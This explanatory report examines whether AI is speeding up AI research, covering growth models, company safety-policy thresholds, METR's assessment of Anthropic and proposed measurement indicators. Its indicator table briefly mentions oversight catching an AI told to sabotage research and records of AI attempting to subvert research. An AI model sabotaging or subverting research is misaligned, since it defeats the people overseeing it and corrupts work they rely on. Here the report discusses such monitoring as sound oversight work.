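The 13% figure depends on the assumption that AI work can always make up for a shortage of work that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues believe that real economies have bottlenecks where it cannot. Each additional AI worker then adds less than the last, and growth slows unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In their model, "explosive" describes the eventual shape of growth and not a minimum speed, and they note that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach its singularity.

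Ord cites their work as an example of the continuous models that he criticises. His objection refutes the literal prediction of infinite output, but it weakens the six-year estimate less. In Solomonoff's example, a one-month minimum changed nothing in the first 46 months of a 48-month path. If the rest of the model were right, growth could still become extreme in about six years before a minimum generation time limited it. The bottlenecks are a stronger reason to doubt the estimate, since the simulation leaves them out from the start.

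### Recursive criticality and waiting periods

The length of a round is also important in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which develops the comparison with a nuclear reactor that Yudkowsky made in 2013. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

Suppose a small improvement in AI could make later research more productive by a, a fraction χ (chi) of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next system, and further progress becomes harder by σ. R is a times χ, divided by σ. If a is 10%, χ is 60% and σ is 4%, R is 1.5. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

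In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R, so a company can progress very quickly with R below 1. R can also pass 1 without anybody noticing, because the gains grow slowly at first. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, so a steep rise in benchmark scores cannot establish that self-amplification is happening.

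The length of the development cycle limits how fast the gains can grow. With R at 1.5, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however much research the company does. That is about 2.3-fold a year with six-month cycles and fivefold with three-month cycles.

R may not stay above 1. In Burtsev's main example, σ is 2/(1 − x), where x rises from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. If the benefit that gets through, χa, stayed at 4, R would start at 2 and fall below 1 halfway to the limit. A new scientific approach could raise R again. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured R for a real company.

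Burtsev also applied the idea to several companies at once. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company is self-amplifying alone, but together they produce 1.1 units of further improvement from each unit. This matters to the old dispute about locality because it shows how ideas spreading between rivals could cause an explosion that no single project could have produced.

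Of these quantities, generation time is the easiest for a government to regulate. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would directly lengthen generation time. If a 60-day wait followed every doubling in Solomonoff's example, a millionfold gain would take about seven years instead of just under four. With a 90-day wait, it would take almost nine.

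A wait of this kind would rule out a singularity only if it applied to every important improvement. It also doesn't limit how much better each new model is than the last, so progress could keep accelerating if the steps became larger. Ord mentions other rules, including a limit on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. A monthly limit would control the speed of progress directly, but regulators would need an agreed scale of capability to enforce it. To enforce Amodei's rule, they would only need to track the time between models and decide which models are "much stronger".

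## How AI companies define and measure a speed-up in their own research

The leading AI companies already have to judge how much AI is speeding up their research, because their voluntary safety policies contain thresholds for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most precise definition. Anthropic considers its threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
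- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI has automated some of the research.

Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as an observed or expected doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

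Doubling the pace of AI progress can require tripling the pace of software progress. In an example from Anthropic, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two ordinary years of progress into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which is three ordinary years of improvement.

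### How the thresholds differ

The table compares Anthropic's threshold for acceleration with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Policy | What must happen | Baseline | Factor | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall AI progress speeds up, substantially because of automation | Progress without significant help from AI | 2 | Not stated |
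| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None | Not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time | Progress in 2024 | 5 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress speeds up substantially | Historical rates | None | Not stated |

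Anthropic set its threshold at a factor of two and OpenAI at a factor of five, so a company whose rate of progress had tripled would meet only Anthropic's. Google DeepMind would decide for itself what speed-up counted as substantial. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had tests for full automation. At OpenAI, a superhuman AI research scientist was enough to reach the "Critical" level, while Google DeepMind had a separate level for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost.

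The companies' planned responses also differ. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommended stronger protection against the theft of its models. Anthropic's policy does not require a pause, but the company plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish risk reports that at least one independent expert has reviewed.

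Anthropic also recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even the most capable governments could not steal its models, that malicious employees could not misuse them and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard alone, because less careful companies might then set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic still commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. Crossing the threshold therefore leads mainly to more security work and disclosure, and has little direct effect on how fast Anthropic develops AI.

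Anthropic has changed its definition several times. In March 2025 it separated AI that could fully automate entry-level research from AI that could dramatically accelerate progress, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and set the new threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the progress itself.

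The current version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as in force on 2 December, no longer uses 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. This could change the threshold considerably. If capability had grown by 10 points a year in that period and later by 14 without much help from AI, the threshold would rise from 20 points a year to 28.

### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the updated threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's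 main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, but anyone applying a numerical threshold has to treat them differently.

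METR published that review alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use.

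The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the scale that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

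A factor of 2 is well inside the confidence interval, so the benchmark data cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration does not settle the question either. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than double, but Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

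Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its access to the evidence still makes its judgement more credible than a guess from public data. METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, but AP (2026) omitted that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

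Anthropic changed its assessment within days. On 2 November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

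Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on an acceleration it expects but has not yet observed. This makes the threshold more useful as a warning, but it also makes Anthropic's announcement partly a forecast, which is weaker evidence of a doubling than a measurement would be.

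### What the companies publish about AI's work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more detailed data about the company's own work. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year earlier. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the tasks with the least clearly defined goals, up from about 26% six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

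Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its value. Discussing the figure, METR's Thomas Kwa considers an engineer who spends half the day coding and half on other work, with every piece of code needing a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that the other work has also become faster, or that engineers now do less of it for each line. In the second case, much of the additional code may be worth little. One person replied to Kwa that they were testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

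Staff estimates come closer to measuring productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers that found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The two surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so comparing them does not show how much more Anthropic's staff benefit.

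METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the questions' lack of detail. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. A larger sample would not fix this problem if most respondents make the same error.

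In one test, Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the original code is, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

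In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured their progress as the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

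In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the AI useful, since they could have used the same chips to run experiments. But the figure measures an input to research, so it doesn't show how much more research OpenAI produced.

### Whether AI can choose what to study

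Most of these figures concern carrying out research that people have planned. Anthropic acknowledges that people are still better at choosing problems, judging results and recognising dead ends. To test this kind of judgement, the company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

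The comparison favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next step was good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

Evidence from outside the companies is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto in which AI's research ideas received high ratings compared with people's. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found weaknesses in both AI's research judgement and its execution.

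### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if accurate, none of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a given speed-up in AI progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Researchers improve algorithms, but AI also improves because companies train it with more computing power. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so working twice as fast does not double the rate at which they find better algorithms.

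Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally for research. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of researchers' speed. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally to ordinary AI progress, as in Anthropic's example, the overall pace is the average of the new algorithmic pace and the unchanged pace of growth in training compute. The table shows the results before ideas become harder to find.

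| Speed of researchers' work | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would therefore make overall progress only about one and a half times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra estimates that they would now need to work about ten times as fast, because several months of rapid progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. She describes this as giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. This would help more than giving each of them ten times as many colleagues, who would get in one another's way.

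Anthropic's staff have informally reported working about twelve times as fast with the company's internal models. Cotra notes that this fits her estimate of the required speed surprisingly well, and she judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The agreement gives her estimate some support, but both figures are uncertain. The staff reports have the weaknesses that METR identified in earlier surveys, and the required speed would be quite different if computing power for experiments mattered much more than labour.

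### Friction and "lossy" self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI helps improve AI but argues that friction makes the process "lossy". In Burtsev's model of self-improvement, this means that χ, the share of a benefit that survives to the next generation of systems, is well below 1. A tenfold gain in coding could then become a twofold gain in research and a still smaller gain in the next model.

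At Anthropic, as Claude wrote more code, people could not review it quickly enough, and review became a new bottleneck. Staff also produced far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much the whole process can speed up.

Friction can also decrease. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes to its code. In the company's test on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also argues that most AI progress comes from many small improvements rather than rare insights, so automating routine work could accelerate progress even if people kept choosing the research directions.

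Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This weakens the claim that friction has already stopped the feedback, but a bottleneck may appear only once the rest of the research is much faster. Lambert's argument is a good reason not to treat a gain in coding as an equal gain in AI progress. But it can't settle whether progress will keep accelerating until somebody estimates how much of each gain remains after friction.

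### The test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues propose a way to estimate this. They follow a gain around the feedback loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI, then to more productive research, and back to better algorithms. At each step they use an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if three elasticities multiplied together exceed 1:

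return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They estimate the terms as follows:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
2. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. On the ECI, this means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
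3. The response of research effort to capability is unknown. For the product to reach 1, it must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

At exactly that level, doubling algorithmic efficiency would add 4.5 ECI points, and those points would double research effort. With a return of 1, the extra effort would offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the next doubling of efficiency would take as long as the last. If research effort grew by more than 15% per point, each doubling would be faster than the one before.

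To estimate the product of the three elasticities, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity rose by an average of about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). The product is then about 0.56, which means that better AI speeds up research, but not by enough to sustain the acceleration on its own.

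Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. The 9% may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research effort also includes more than researchers' labour. If computing for experiments made up half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would only double total effort, or raise it by about 4% per ECI point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI made research 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, and four times as productive as at the start by the end of the last six. The gain would be 4% per point over the first ten but 18% per point over the last six, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

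The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly algorithms have improved. The table keeps their other assumptions, including that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | About 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | About 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | About 13% |
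| 10-fold | 2.1 | About 7% |

All four growth rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the highest is correct, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to reach the threshold. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in computing for coding AI makes it plausible that research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, in which case the threshold would be higher. The calculation therefore cannot show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

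The estimate of 6.5 is firmer. Cunningham and colleagues took it from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, which have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over a wide range. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, the estimate implies that scores rise by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured. But the estimate assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in compute. This would be wrong if better algorithms help mainly when training runs also grow.

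The feedback estimated from the newer staff reports depends heavily on how fast Anthropic's models improved, which is unknown. If AI's benefit to the company's researchers really rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in early November, and capability grew at 14 ECI points a year, the benefit rose about 13% per point. If capability grew twice as fast, the benefit rose only about 6% per point. Faster progress makes the feedback look weaker because the same productivity gain is spread over more points.

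AI companies could provide much better data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided and how many technical advances come from AI. They found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research. A company could also assign different models to researchers at random and compare the results, which would measure the unknown term directly. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or twice both.

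Even good data might cover only part of AI's abilities. AI could become much better at improving algorithms and at other work that computers can check, while improving slowly at work in the wider economy. The loop would then meet the test, and researchers would see a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms, but other people might notice little change.

### Indicators that companies could report

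*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 indicators to track how much research AI does, how fast AI improves and whether people can still oversee the work.

| How companies would collect the data | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; the results of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing needed for a given level of performance |
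| Staff surveys | How much AI helps with different kinds of research; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work under different levels of review; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company accounts and rules | The number, seniority and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

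Several of these measures would supply the data that the test for self-sustaining acceleration lacks. The fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance measures how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Data on how companies divide their computing, and what share of their spending goes to it, would help show how quickly research effort is growing.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together because no single one is enough. A rising share of spending on computing, for example, might mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that the company is training larger models. It would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people also found more defects in its work. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI helps safety research with how much it helps make AI more capable, because faster progress is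 more dangerous if safety work does not speed up too.

Companies could easily provide some of the data, since they already know how many researchers they employ and how much they spend on computing. Tracking defects would take much more work, because someone would have to label AI's contributions and later check which had failed. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication only as industry-wide totals.

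*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises two objections to this approach. Many of the indicators change only after automation has happened, and the proposal does not specify what value of any indicator would mean the risk was too high. Anthropic's policy addresses the second objection with its factor of two, but not the first. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company told investors that it had noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred. A fixed wait before a company may use a new model for research avoids this problem, because it applies whether or not anybody has detected an acceleration.
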